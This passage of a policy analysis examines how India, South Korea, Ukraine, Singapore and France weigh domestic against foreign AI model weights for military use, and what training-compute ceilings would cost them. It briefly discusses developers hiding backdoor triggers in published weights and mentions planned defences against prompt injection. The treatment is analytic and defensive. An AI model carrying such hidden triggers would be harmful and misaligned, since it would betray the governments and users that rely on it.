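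In November 2026 Sarvam opened a commercial platform that sells access to its own models and to those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A department that wanted to avoid Chinese models could therefore not assume that buying from Sarvam was enough. Critics asked whether the platform was consistent with public support for sovereign AI. Sarvam's co-founder replied that it ran on privately funded chips and that the subsidised computing, which had ended in March, had gone into the company's own models. The top official at India's electronics and information technology ministry saw no contradiction.

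### The proposal to keep foreign models out of defence

On 9 November 2026, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* quoted unnamed senior officials on a plan to steer government-run critical sectors, such as defence and aerospace, towards Indian models. One official said this could include asking critical central and state departments to completely avoid frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies. Defence bodies already working on their own isolated language models had been asked to review how they could use the Mission's models.

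No order had followed by early December, and a computer science student writing in Rising Kashmir, a regional newspaper, noted that no ministry had confirmed the plan on the record. The published account therefore describes only what some officials would like, and it omits details that would determine how much a ban would cost.

The officials did not say whether a ban would cover downloaded foreign weights as well as hosted services such as ChatGPT. The armed forces' own isolated systems would be hard to classify if any of them started from foreign weights, as Sarvam-M did, because the government would have to decide whether Indian fine-tuning had made them Indian. A ban on foreign "frontier models" may also not cover older or smaller ones.

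One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or any test, so the claim is untested. The best published evidence for Sarvam and BharatGen comes largely from their developers, who choose the benchmarks and the models to compare against.

A model's percentage of frontier performance also depends on the test. If a strong model answers 95 of 100 easy questions and a weaker one answers 76, the weaker one reaches 80 percent of the stronger one's score. On a harder test the same models might score 60 and 10, which would put the weaker one at about 17 percent. South Korea's government said that AI for Everyone reached 90 percent of the performance of foreign paid services, while the best Korean model on the December list had about a fifth of the leader's score. The two figures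 do not measure the same thing, because the service can combine several models, including some foreign ones. An industry source quoted by The Elec asked the government to publish which services it had compared, how it had compared them, and how far it had relied on foreign models. The same details would be needed to interpret the Indian figure.

### Why officials want domestic models

Officials in both countries give several reasons, and a programme can serve one of them well and another badly.

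| Motive | Country | What officials or their programmes aim for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | South Korea | Avoiding a widening gap with countries that have frontier AI | Nam |
| Access | India | Enough domestic capability for use in crucial sectors | Business Standard |
| Security | South Korea | Defence against AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Park |
| Security | India | Domestic models in defence and aerospace first | Business Standard |
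| Language | South Korea | Strong Korean, which the ministry praised in SK Telecom's model | Lee |
| Language | India | Models based on Indian languages and data | Newspim |
| Industry | South Korea | Korean AI companies that can compete worldwide | Inven Global |
| Industry | India | Wider uses for the models that the 12 developers build | Business Standard |

None of these statements mentions backdoors or political slant. Indian officials singled out defence, which hints at a security concern, but they did not describe a threat. In South Korea, the more ambitious spending followed Mythos, a closed model that no foreign government could download. Distrust there was mostly about access to closed models, so an archive of open weights would not have helped.

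Language is a weaker argument for domestic pretraining than it looks. Newspim reports that K-EXAONE 2.0 scored lower on professional knowledge in Korean than Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in LG's own technical report. Those models were trained on far more text overall, which apparently outweighed LG's knowledge of the home market. India may have a better case, because some of its languages have little text online and foreign developers have less reason to collect more. But the writer in Rising Kashmir points out that Indian developers concentrate on Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Marathi, and that most work on Kashmiri has come from small efforts, including a chatbot that one young developer built without funding.

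### The dependencies that remain

The same writer's main objection is that an order to switch could replace a risk of leaks with a risk of errors. If a model misses a fifth of what the best models get right, that hardly matters for a school essay, but a defence analyst may act on a wrong summary. The comparison is a little unfair to domestic models, since foreign models make mistakes too and an analyst can check important summaries against the originals. The objection is still a strong reason to test both on the ministry's own documents before banning either.

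Both countries still depend on foreign chips. Most of India's shared GPUs are Nvidia H100s and H200s, and the Korean teams train on Nvidia B200s. LG opened access to K-EXAONE 2.5 at an Nvidia event in Seoul and is considering using Nvidia software to run it more efficiently. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. At the October hearing, a lawmaker asked Bae for a plan to bring in Korean AI chips.

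India's spending has also been slow. The government released ₹379 crore for the Mission in the 2025–26 financial year, against a revised estimate of ₹800 crore, according to figures it gave parliament that were cited in Rising Kashmir. By April 2026 it had released nothing from the following year's ₹1,000 crore. At that pace, departments could be ordered to use Indian models before the developers have the computing power to improve them. The writer wants the government first to publish results on real tests and name the languages each model supports. The armed forces need not wait for those results on Sarvam's two main models, since they can download the weights and run the tests on an isolated network.

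## Ukraine, Singapore and France: three ways to get a trusted military model

South Korea and India are paying domestic companies to pretrain models that their armed forces may one day use. In Ukraine, Singapore and France, the military has been an intended user from the start. Ukraine is adapting American model weights. Singapore's defence laboratory trains its own models with help from the French company Mistral, and France buys Mistral's models.

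### Ukraine adapts Google's Gemma

In June 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation signed a memorandum with Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, to build a national language model. Kyivstar recruits the team, trains the model and pays for it, while the ministry gathers data and coordinates outside experts, according to Ekonomichna Pravda (2026), a Ukrainian business newspaper. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said Kyivstar would pay because wartime budgets had to go to defence, and would later transfer the model to the state, according to UNN's *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*. If the transfer includes the weights and the right to use them for any purpose, Ukraine will avoid the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic.

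In December 2025 the partners announced that they would start from Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. They had never planned to pretrain a model from scratch. The ministry said it had looked at how well each candidate already handled Ukrainian and how controllable it was during training, according to Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*. Llama and Mistral's models were also considered. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister, said Ukraine had rejected DeepSeek and Qwen. It had also avoided closed systems such as ChatGPT, because the military wanted AI inside the software it uses to coordinate troops and monitor the enemy (Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025)).

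Kyivstar's choice of Google was also partly a matter of alliance policy. The company said the choice strengthened technological and economic ties with the United States, which its Nasdaq listing that August had already deepened.

In July 2026 Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, said Ukraine would generally favour models it can run on its own servers and limit its use of those that stay under the provider's control, such as the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the American order that had cut off Anthropic's strongest models a month earlier showed that AI sovereignty was "a necessity". Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, also report that the ministry had compared Gemma with Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kyslyi said Gemma and Mistral had matched hosted models on many performance tests,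 but the article gives no scores.

Kyslyi also said a model's origin was not the deciding factor. He called the model "essentially a commodity" and said there were no restrictions on a vendor that lets Ukraine run its model on Ukrainian infrastructure. Qwen would qualify under that rule, although Bornyakov had ruled it out ten months earlier. The policy may have changed, or the rule may cover only ordinary purchases, with a stricter standard for the national model's base model. All the candidates Kyslyi named were American or French.

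Ukrainian control does nothing about behaviour already in the weights, so by choosing Gemma, Ukraine decided in effect to trust Google on that point.

### Exceptions to the rule

Ukraine does not yet follow its own rule everywhere. The assistant in Diia, the government's app for public services, runs on Google's hosted Gemini model through servers in the European Union. Google supplies it for free, and Kyslyi calls it an interim solution. In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation writes that the arrangement ensures complete privacy because Gemini neither stores users' data nor trains on it. Yet Kyslyi's team strips personal details from every query before sending it, because Ukraine does not control the model. This sensible precaution suggests that officials put limited weight on the promise.

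The war also complicates the usual case for keeping everything at home. The ministry says it moved government data from local servers to Google's cloud to protect it from Russian missiles and cyberattacks. A data centre in Kyiv is beyond the reach of an American export order, but it is exposed to missiles and power cuts. Kyivstar has installed more than 3,500 backup generators. A ministry at war may reasonably want one copy of a model on its own machines and another somewhere safer.

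Ukraine also lacks the chips to train the model. Reuters described a plan to train it on Google's processors outside the country and then move the finished model to Ukrainian data centres. The training material comes from more than 90 institutions and includes court registries and records of Russian actions during the war, so some sensitive text would pass through an ally's machines. Lo Nostro and Marchandon report in *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity* that an Nvidia manager said at a 2026 event that Ukraine did not have the computing infrastructure to keep the value of its own data at home. In June 2026, Kyivstar, its largest shareholder VEON and the economy ministry signed a memorandum on building an AI data centre in Ukraine, so far only a statement of intent.

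### Whether the Ukrainian model is ready

Ukrainians chose the name Siaivo ("radiance") for the model in a vote on Diia. The model is late. The partners first promised a version by December 2025, then a public test in spring 2026. In July, Reuters expected a release in the autumn. In August, the new digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, told Ekonomichna Pravda (Економічна правда, 2026) that a test version would be ready by the end of December and open to the public in January 2027. Kyslyi confirmed those dates in October, according to the financial site Minfin (Мінфін, 2026).

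In June the team was still finishing a trial model with four billion weights, which it built to rehearse training, testing and evaluation before spending money on a larger one. Internetua, a Ukrainian technology site, wrote in August that a small prototype had passed a closed test in June 2025. The partners only signed their memorandum that month, so June 2026 is more likely. Internetua reported that on 9 November the project was still recruiting volunteers to compare machine-read text with scans of archive documents. The same month Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, told investors that the company had received access to the first Ukrainian datasets and that "the process is under way" (Interfax-Ukraine's *Kyivstar aims to become leading AI player in Ukraine* (2026)).

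By mid-November nobody had announced a release, so no outsider could test the model. More than 70 experts will assess its Ukrainian, its knowledge of history and law, and its resistance to disinformation, bias and invented answers. The developers expect attacks as soon as the model is public and are working on defences against prompt injection, the technique behind the hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. In these plans they mention no search for hidden triggers in Gemma's weights and no test on military tasks, though the armed forces may run such tests in secret. In *Looking for data and experts to develop the Ukrainian Large Language Model*, the ministry lists defence services among those that will rely on the training data.

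Siaivo will not compete with the strongest hosted models. Minfin and Internetua both say it is based on Gemma 3, though Ekonomichna Pravda has also named the newer Gemma 4. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in Kimi K3. In a June interview with 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster, Kyslyi conceded that it was hard to match the quality of OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, but argued that open models were already good enough for most tasks and that keeping data in Ukraine mattered more. He also thought that a small model connected to the right documents would often be enough. That seems right for an officer looking for a passage in a manual, but much less so for cyber defence.

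A delay does Ukraine less harm because other teams have already adapted the same weights. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, has released a second version of MamayLM, a family of Ukrainian models with 12 and 27 billion weights that also started from Gemma 3. Users had downloaded the first version more than 54,000 times. Ukrainian researchers made another Gemma-based model, Lapa, and replaced 80,000 of the roughly 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The same Ukrainian text now takes about a third fewer tokens, which makes the model cheaper to run. Lviv Polytechnic, a university that contributed to Lapa, recommends it for security technologies and other fields where foreign models are undesirable, although Lapa itself was adapted from Google's weights.

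Siaivo would add a much larger body of Ukrainian text, including ten terabytes from the state archives, partly for political reasons. Kyslyi says that Russian propaganda gets into training sets because there is more text in Russian online, and that adding Ukrainian text reduces its share. The slant he worries about comes from Russia, which does not own the model. Continued training on Ukrainian sources should help, but whatever Russian material Google used in pretraining will still have shaped the base model. The ministry could measure the remaining slant by asking Gemma and Siaivo the same questions about the war.

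### Singapore's defence laboratory and its civilian counterpart

DSO National Laboratories is Singapore's largest defence research organisation, with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists. Hai Leong Chieu, who leads its language model research, says DSO has always aimed to be able to pretrain its own models. DSO wants its users to run the models on their own premises, where no outside vendor or supply problem can interrupt access.

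Chieu explains this aim in Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, an account of the French company's work with DSO. DSO had pretrained its own models for years but had little experience with large mixture-of-experts models, which Mistral had already built and deployed. The two teams developed a multilingual mixture-of-experts model in a shared working environment, using tools that Mistral now sells as Forge. Some of the training text came through AI Singapore, the national AI programme. Chieu particularly valued Mistral's expertise because published research often lags behind what works in practice, and his team could not have learned this practical knowledge from downloaded weights.

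In a second phase, the partners are building small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field. A drone cannot rely on a link to a distant server, especially if an enemy is jamming the signal, so the weights have to be on board.

Mistral published this account to sell Forge. It says the joint model led its class on Southeast Asian language benchmarks and met DSO's threshold for operational use, but it gives no scores, model size or volume of training text. The most important omission is how the model's training began. Mistral says DSO needed to train models from scratch and that the two teams "co-developed" one, but it does not state that this model started from random numbers rather than from Mistral's existing weights. Naver lost its place in the Korean competition over a similar detail. The account is therefore good evidence of what DSO wants and can do, but weaker evidence of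 where this model's weights came from.

If the model did start from random weights, Singapore still depended on foreign tools and advice. These are easier to check than foreign weights, because engineers can read training code line by line and record the data used. DSO's staff worked in the same environment as Mistral's, so they were well placed to notice anything odd. A careful attacker could still hide a change in a complicated training program, as one did in xz Utils, an ordinary software package.

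AI Singapore also develops SEA-LION, a civilian model. Its team first built small versions of its own, then switched to Meta's Llama. By the end of 2025 the project had also built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to consensusdrift. The programme that supplied text to the defence laboratory was therefore willing to use Chinese weights in its own product.

Singapore therefore has no general objection to Chinese weights, but its defence establishment does not consider foreign weights sufficient for everything, since DSO paid for its own pretraining. The most likely explanation is that a flaw in a drone's software could kill someone, while a flaw in a public translation tool would be embarrassing. However, Chieu does not mention backdoors or slant. He cites independence from suppliers, which an archived copy of Qwen would also provide until DSO needed a better model. DSO may also want models in shapes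 and sizes that no supplier publishes, such as one small enough for a particular drone.

### France buys from a domestic company

The French armed forces ministry set out a military AI strategy in 2024 that relies on technology developed in France. That year it also created an agency, AMIAD, to speed up the use of AI across the services. Late in 2024 the ministry launched GenIAI, a platform on its secure internal network for translation, document summaries and administrative work. The platform has since passed 100,000 users. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that the ministry has favoured Mistral's models over those of foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, under AMIAD's supervision.

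France is closer to the American position than to the Ukrainian one. Private investors have already paid a domestic company to pretrain models, so the ministry can refuse foreign weights and buy French ones. However, France has only one such company, while the United States has several. Developments Today's *Europe's AI sovereignty debate reaches the defense stack*, which summarises reporting by The Decoder, describes Mistral as the only EU company with competitive language models. A ministry with one acceptable supplier has little bargaining power on price, and few options if the company objects to a military use or is sold.

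Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, tried to settle doubts about the company's ownership by telling a French commission of inquiry that American investors hold less than 30 percent of it. He said Mistral would have preferred European capital but could not find enough, and that it plans to stay independent and eventually list its shares. French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors, which protects the armed forces more than Mensch's stated plans do.

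### The warning about French army code

At the same hearing, Mensch argued that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code. He warned that once a military builds its working methods around an outside system, it will struggle to stop depending on it.

Mensch sells the obvious alternative, so the army should discount his advice, but his underlying worry is sound. A scan produces a list of weaknesses in the country's weapons and networks, and if the scanner is a hosted model, the supplier's machines process both the code and the list. If someone copies the list, no contract can undo that. The lock-in he describes seems a lesser problem, since an army can switch code scanners fairly easily. The American order of June 2026 also partly supports him, because it stopped foreign customers from using Mythos at all, whatever their working methods.

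Mensch's other claim, that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, is harder to accept. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found it well behind the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so he may still be right about scanning. France would then lose nothing by using Mistral on an isolated network, but if he is wrong, refusing to use Mythos leaves flaws in French code that an attacker with a better model could find. The ministry could easily settle the question by giving Mythos and a Mistral model some old code whose flaws it has already fixed. The European Union was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their strongest cybersecurity models, so European officials evidently think they would gain something from them.

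The French models depend on much foreign hardware. Since September 2025 the ministry has used ASGARD, which RSIS calls Europe's most powerful supercomputer dedicated to defence AI. The French telecoms company Orange manages its software and the French state controls its operation, but the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and its processors come from Nvidia. The ministry admits this dependence. For now it applies strict data security when it deals with foreign companies, and in the longer run it wants European industry to be able to make advanced hardware. If American sales stopped, ASGARD would keep running but would be hard to repair or expand.

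France also hopes to supply military AI to other countries. RSIS describes this as a "third way" for those that do not want to depend on either the United States or China. Mistral's work for DSO fits that description, although Chieu says he chose the company for its record with mixture-of-experts models and does not mention its nationality.

| | Ukraine | Singapore (DSO) | France |
|---|---|---|---|
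| Who pretrains the weights | Google | DSO together with Mistral, by Mistral's account | Mistral |
| Who pays for the model | Kyivstar | The defence laboratory | Mistral's investors and customers |
| Where the military runs it | Ukrainian data centres, once the model is ready | The users' own premises | The ministry's internal network |
| What stays foreign | Base weights and training chips | Training tools and expertise | Supercomputer, chips and part of Mistral's ownership |

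### How many national projects adapt foreign weights

These three countries may not be typical. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects that covers a wider group of countries. In the index, which one of its compilers describes in the newsletter consensusdrift, pretraining from scratch is almost as common as adapting existing weights. The 23 projects that start at least partly from existing weights name 36 base models in total, because some use several.

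| Base model family | Developer's country | Times used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | United States | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma (Google) | United States | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5 | 14% |
| Whisper (OpenAI, speech recognition) | United States | 3 | 8% |
| Other | Not given | 1 | 3% |

American companies account for almost two thirds of the total. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have national models built on Llama, while those built on Mistral's weights include Denmark's, Bulgaria's and Poland's. After Poland's model in February 2025, the index records no new project built on Mistral's weights that year. Europe's new models increasingly came from projects that pretrained from scratch, such as Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM.

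Use of Qwen, by contrast, grew. SEA-LION was the only project launched before 2025 that used it, but in 2025 a new Qwen-based project appeared every quarter, two of them in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data centre project with American companies. The Emirates evidently saw no conflict between using American chips and Chinese weights. If Qwen kept up that pace, consensusdrift estimates that about a quarter of new national models would be built on Chinese weights by the end of 2027. But four projects are weak evidence of a trend, and Alibaba had already signalled that it might publish less.

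For armed forces the count has serious gaps. It stops in January 2026, before the American order against Anthropic and China's draft controls, and it gives no separate figure for military models. It probably misses many of them, because a general staff would not normally publish a model trained on its own reports, and 43 of the 50 language model projects in the count have published their weights or promised to. Only three are clearly closed, among them Oman's Moein, a model for internal government use. A country's military models can also differ greatly from those in the index. The index lists Singapore's SEA-LION as an adaptation of foreign weights, while the country's defence laboratory says it trains from scratch.

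Llama's lead in these figures is also partly due to Meta publishing good models early and often. In 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's new Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. If American companies publish fewer models, some governments will turn to Gemma or Mistral, and others may decide that pretraining at home is more reliable.

### Why an ally's weights may be acceptable

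Any developer could use the methods from the backdoor experiments. Google could hide a trigger in Gemma as Alibaba could in Qwen, and a Ukrainian ministry could not prove that either model was clean. Ukraine still accepted Gemma and refused Qwen, which makes sense if it judged the developers' motives rather than the model weights.

A state can estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that the developer planted something, the chance that anyone would use it, and the damage it would do. The damage may be similar for an American and a Chinese model, but the probabilities differ. The United States supplies Ukraine with weapons and intelligence and would gain little by sabotaging its staff software. China has no alliance with Ukraine and is Russia's most important economic partner. Beijing might not want to intervene in the war, but Ukraine cannot be as sure of its intentions as of Washington's.

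An ally can also apply pressure without a backdoor. In March 2025 Washington openly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to press Kyiv over peace talks. A government that can cut off satellite images has little need for a trigger in a language model. The risk to Ukraine from its ally is therefore mostly withdrawal, and running the weights on its own servers guards against that. This precaution does not protect against hidden behaviour in a rival's model, so Kyslyi's rule about Ukrainian control is a complete policy only for weights from countries that Ukraine already trusts.

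Slant works in a similar way. Chupilkin found that American models gave two mild technical proposals lower scores when told that Russia supported them. A neutral country might object to that, but a Ukrainian staff officer is unlikely to. Allies often make similar assumptions about the world, but this makes their remaining differences harder to notice.

The choice of model also affects relations with allies. A country that uses an ally's weights is less likely to have trouble connecting its systems to that ally's networks. An American contractor, by contrast, could now face legal problems if a shared planning tool contained DeepSeek. Kyivstar also saw choosing Google as a way to tie Ukraine more closely to the United States.

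Allies have planted backdoors before, which is a reason for caution. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and rigged the machines so that the two agencies could read the messages. Journalists revealed the full story in 2020. The customers included NATO members such as Italy, Greece and Turkey, and many buyers had presumably chosen the company because Switzerland was neutral. A state that trusts Mistral because France is neither America nor China is making a similar judgement.

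The Crypto AG operation was meant for eavesdropping, however, not sabotage. A language model on a network with no outside connection cannot send secrets out, so isolation blocks much of the spying that allies have historically done on one another. The obvious exception is a model that writes or checks encryption software, because a subtle weakness in that code would make every message the army sends out with it easier to decode. An army that otherwise trusts an ally's weights could avoid using them for that task, or have its own cryptographers review the results.

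Countries also differ in which states they count as rivals. Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates have all built on Qwen, and none of them has a military dispute with China. Taiwan, which China threatens to invade, built its national model on Llama. The sample is very small, and Llama was popular everywhere, but the pattern is what one would expect if governments judge a developer's state by how hostile it is likely to be to them.

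Alliances also change faster than armies replace their software. Downloaded weights then have an advantage over hosted models, because the supplier can't alter a stored copy after a quarrel. If the United States and Ukraine fell out in 2028, the copy of Gemma that Ukraine adapted in 2026 would date from when the two countries were on good terms, but Ukraine would have reason to distrust the next release.

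## What a limit on training would cost a state that distrusts foreign weights

Ukraine, Singapore and France chose their models when there was no limit on how much anyone could train. Under a training limit, a state would give up a model it might otherwise have built and use either the best one it could still train at home or the best one it could download. Its loss would depend on how tight the limit was and how much it trusted the downloaded model.

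### A formula for the cost of restraint

The argument that public weights make restraint cheap fits on one line:

Cost of restraint = V(own) − max[V(home), (1 − d) × V(public)]

V(own) is the value of the model the state would train without the limit. V(home) is the value of the best domestic model it can have under the limit, including any it trained before the limit began. V(public) is what the best public weights would be worth to a state that trusted them completely. The discount d, normally between 0 and 1, is the share of V(public) that the state subtracts because it distrusts those weights.

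Suppose, with invented values, that V(own) is 100, V(home) is 60 and V(public) is 90. A state with no distrust (d = 0) uses the public model and loses 10. A state with d = 0.5 values the public model at only 45, so it uses its home model and loses 40. If a looser limit allowed a home model worth 80, the same state would lose 20.

The cost does not keep rising with distrust. In this example it climbs from 10 to 40 as d goes from zero to one third, then stays there, because the state has switched to its own model. The switch happens at

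d = 1 − V(home) / V(public)

In December 2026, the best Korean model had an index score of 14 and Amazon's Ergo had 38. If value were proportional to score, a Korean ministry would have to discount Ergo's value by roughly 63 percent before the Korean model became the better choice. Index scores are a poor measure of military value, but the gap is large.

A discount of one half may sound extreme, but a small chance of great harm is enough to produce it. Suppose there is a probability p that the weights contain a backdoor and that someone uses it, causing a loss L. The expected value of the model is then (1 − p) × V − p × L, which means that

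d = p × (1 + L / V)

If a foreign model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss L of 49 times its value, then d, the fraction of its value expected to be lost to that risk, is 0.5. If L is large enough, d exceeds 1 and the state is better off without the model. L is small when the model translates maintenance manuals and very large when it helps choose targets, so a ministry would need to estimate d separately for each task.

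A limit also holds back the state's rivals and lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but the formula leaves out these benefits. Many governments may not value them much. Stanford FSI reports that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers rarely centre on large shared dangers, which officials tend to see as remote. A government that expects little benefit from a treaty may accept a cost of 10 and refuse a cost of 40.

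### How much computation a national model takes

Whether a limit lowers V(home) depends on the size of national models. The formula used earlier for Chinese models, six operations per active weight for each training token, also gives their training compute. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, come from running the model forward, and about four come from working out how to adjust the weights.

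Switzerland's Apertus 70B uses all its weights for every token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed count of the main operations, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 7 percent higher.

The Korean models use a mixture-of-experts design, so only the weights active for each token count in the estimate. SK Telecom's A.X K1, built for the government's competition, has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for each token. With about 10 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 519 billion weights would give a figure almost sixteen times too high. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the team's planned budget as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips running for 75 days.

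Its successor, A.X K2, has more total weights but the same number of active ones, and it was trained on fewer tokens. The table also includes Upstage's Solar Open 2 and the two Indian models that Sarvam trained from scratch.

| Model | Country | Active weights | Pretraining tokens | FLOP by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | India | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
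| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 15 billion | about 10 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the token counts for the Indian models, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the number of active weights in the larger one. The estimates could be off by perhaps 30 percent. They exclude reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal to the pretraining total.

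### Which ceilings would forbid national models

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest ceiling in the literature, a draft treaty that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Apertus used almost seven times that much, and both SK Telecom models also exceed the limit. Sarvam's models would be legal. Solar Open 2 is so close to the limit that its legality would depend on how the treaty counts computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree on whether to count only pretraining or later stages as well. Upstage also copied about 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's weights from the previous version, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), so a treaty would need a rule on whether to count the computation used to train the copied weights.

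Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues and, separately, Anthony Aguirre would ban runs above 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25.

Existing and draft laws use similar figures for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. China's draft uses 10^26 to decide which models need an export licence. ChinaTalk points out that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has the same threshold.

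| Figure | Where it appears | What happens above it | Models in the first table above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Ban | A.X K2, A.X K1, Apertus |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban | None |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer | None |
| 10^26 | China's draft catalogue | Export licence | None |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban | None |

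A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would therefore allow today's national models but could block the next ones. South Korea's science minister expects a frontier model to have between two and about ten trillion weights. If such a model had the same share of active weights as A.X K2, roughly 5 percent, and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would take between 1.2 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A ban at 10^25 would rule it out, while the two looser treaties would require a licence.

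The 10^24 FLOP ceiling would not stop states from pretraining altogether. A 70-billion-weight model of Apertus's design could train on about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the number Apertus trained on. A team could do better with a sparse design. In Sarvam's own comparison, its larger model scored 88.3 against 87.5 for DeepSeek's R1-0528 on a mathematics competition, 78.7 against 81.0 on graduate-level science questions, and 45.0 against 57.6 on software engineering, where it was well behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the original R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the figure for Sarvam's model. Sarvam chose the tests, but the result fits the wider trend Scher's team cites, in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year.

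The draft treaty would largely stop that trend because it also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. A.X K2 shows what a state could lose. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model beat A.X K1 by more than 30 percentage points on some tests despite training on fewer tokens. The team attributes the gain to better data. It also took the model's method for handling long documents from DeepSeek's published work. If research like DeepSeek's stopped appearing, V(home) would stay close to its level on the day the treaty began.

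### Rules that affect states below the ceiling

The draft treaty's other rules matter at least as much to a distrustful state. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and all six models in the first table are above 10^22. The United States and China would start as the only members of the coalition's executive council. A ministry that refuses American and Chinese weights because it fears those governments would have to let a body they lead approve and monitor its own training. Scher's team lists the leaking of sensitive information among the risks of verification, so a ministry whose training data included secret reports might prefer the foreign weights.

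It would also become harder to run a downloaded model privately. The draft forbids anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Kimi K3 needs 16 H200 chips to serve even a few users, which would put it at the limit, because an H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100. An army that wanted to serve a whole headquarters would need more chips and would have to keep them where inspectors have continuing physical access, at least at first. Isolation is the main protection that downloaded weights offer, so the treaty could raise d while lowering V(home).

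Adapting foreign weights would be easier under the treaty than training a model from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training in the draft. Singapore's continued pretraining of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, on about 200 billion tokens, took roughly 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the treaty counted continued pretraining as post-training, that project would be legal with monitoring, while training Apertus would not. The ceiling would push states towards adapting foreign models, which requires them to trust someone else's pretraining.

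### What the runs cost in money

The limit on training is a bigger obstacle than money. A.X K2 was planned for 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips over about 70 days, or about 860,000 chip-hours. The Korean ministry pays rent that works out to around $6 per chip-hour, and at that rate the run would cost a little over $5 million.

The Apertus team says its figure of 6 million chip-hours leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. It estimates that repeating the training run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $27 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. The team put the electricity at 5 gigawatt-hours, which adds only half a million dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

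The final training run is usually a small part of a model's total cost. For Thomson Reuters it was about 1 percent. Staff, data, failed experiments and the chips to run the finished model could bring the cost of a national programme on the scale of Apertus to $100 million or more over a few years. Most states with a serious defence budget could afford that, so a strict limit on training would prevent many of them from training a model they could pay for.

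### Which states bear the cost

The United States and China already have domestically trained weights, which they would keep under a limit on new training. Neither country would need foreign models, so distrusting them would make no difference. The values in the next table are also invented.

| State | V(own) | V(home) | V(public) | Cost at d = 0 | Cost at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with strong weights of its own | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
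| Ambitious state without them | 100 | 60 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| State whose planned model fits under the limit | 60 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

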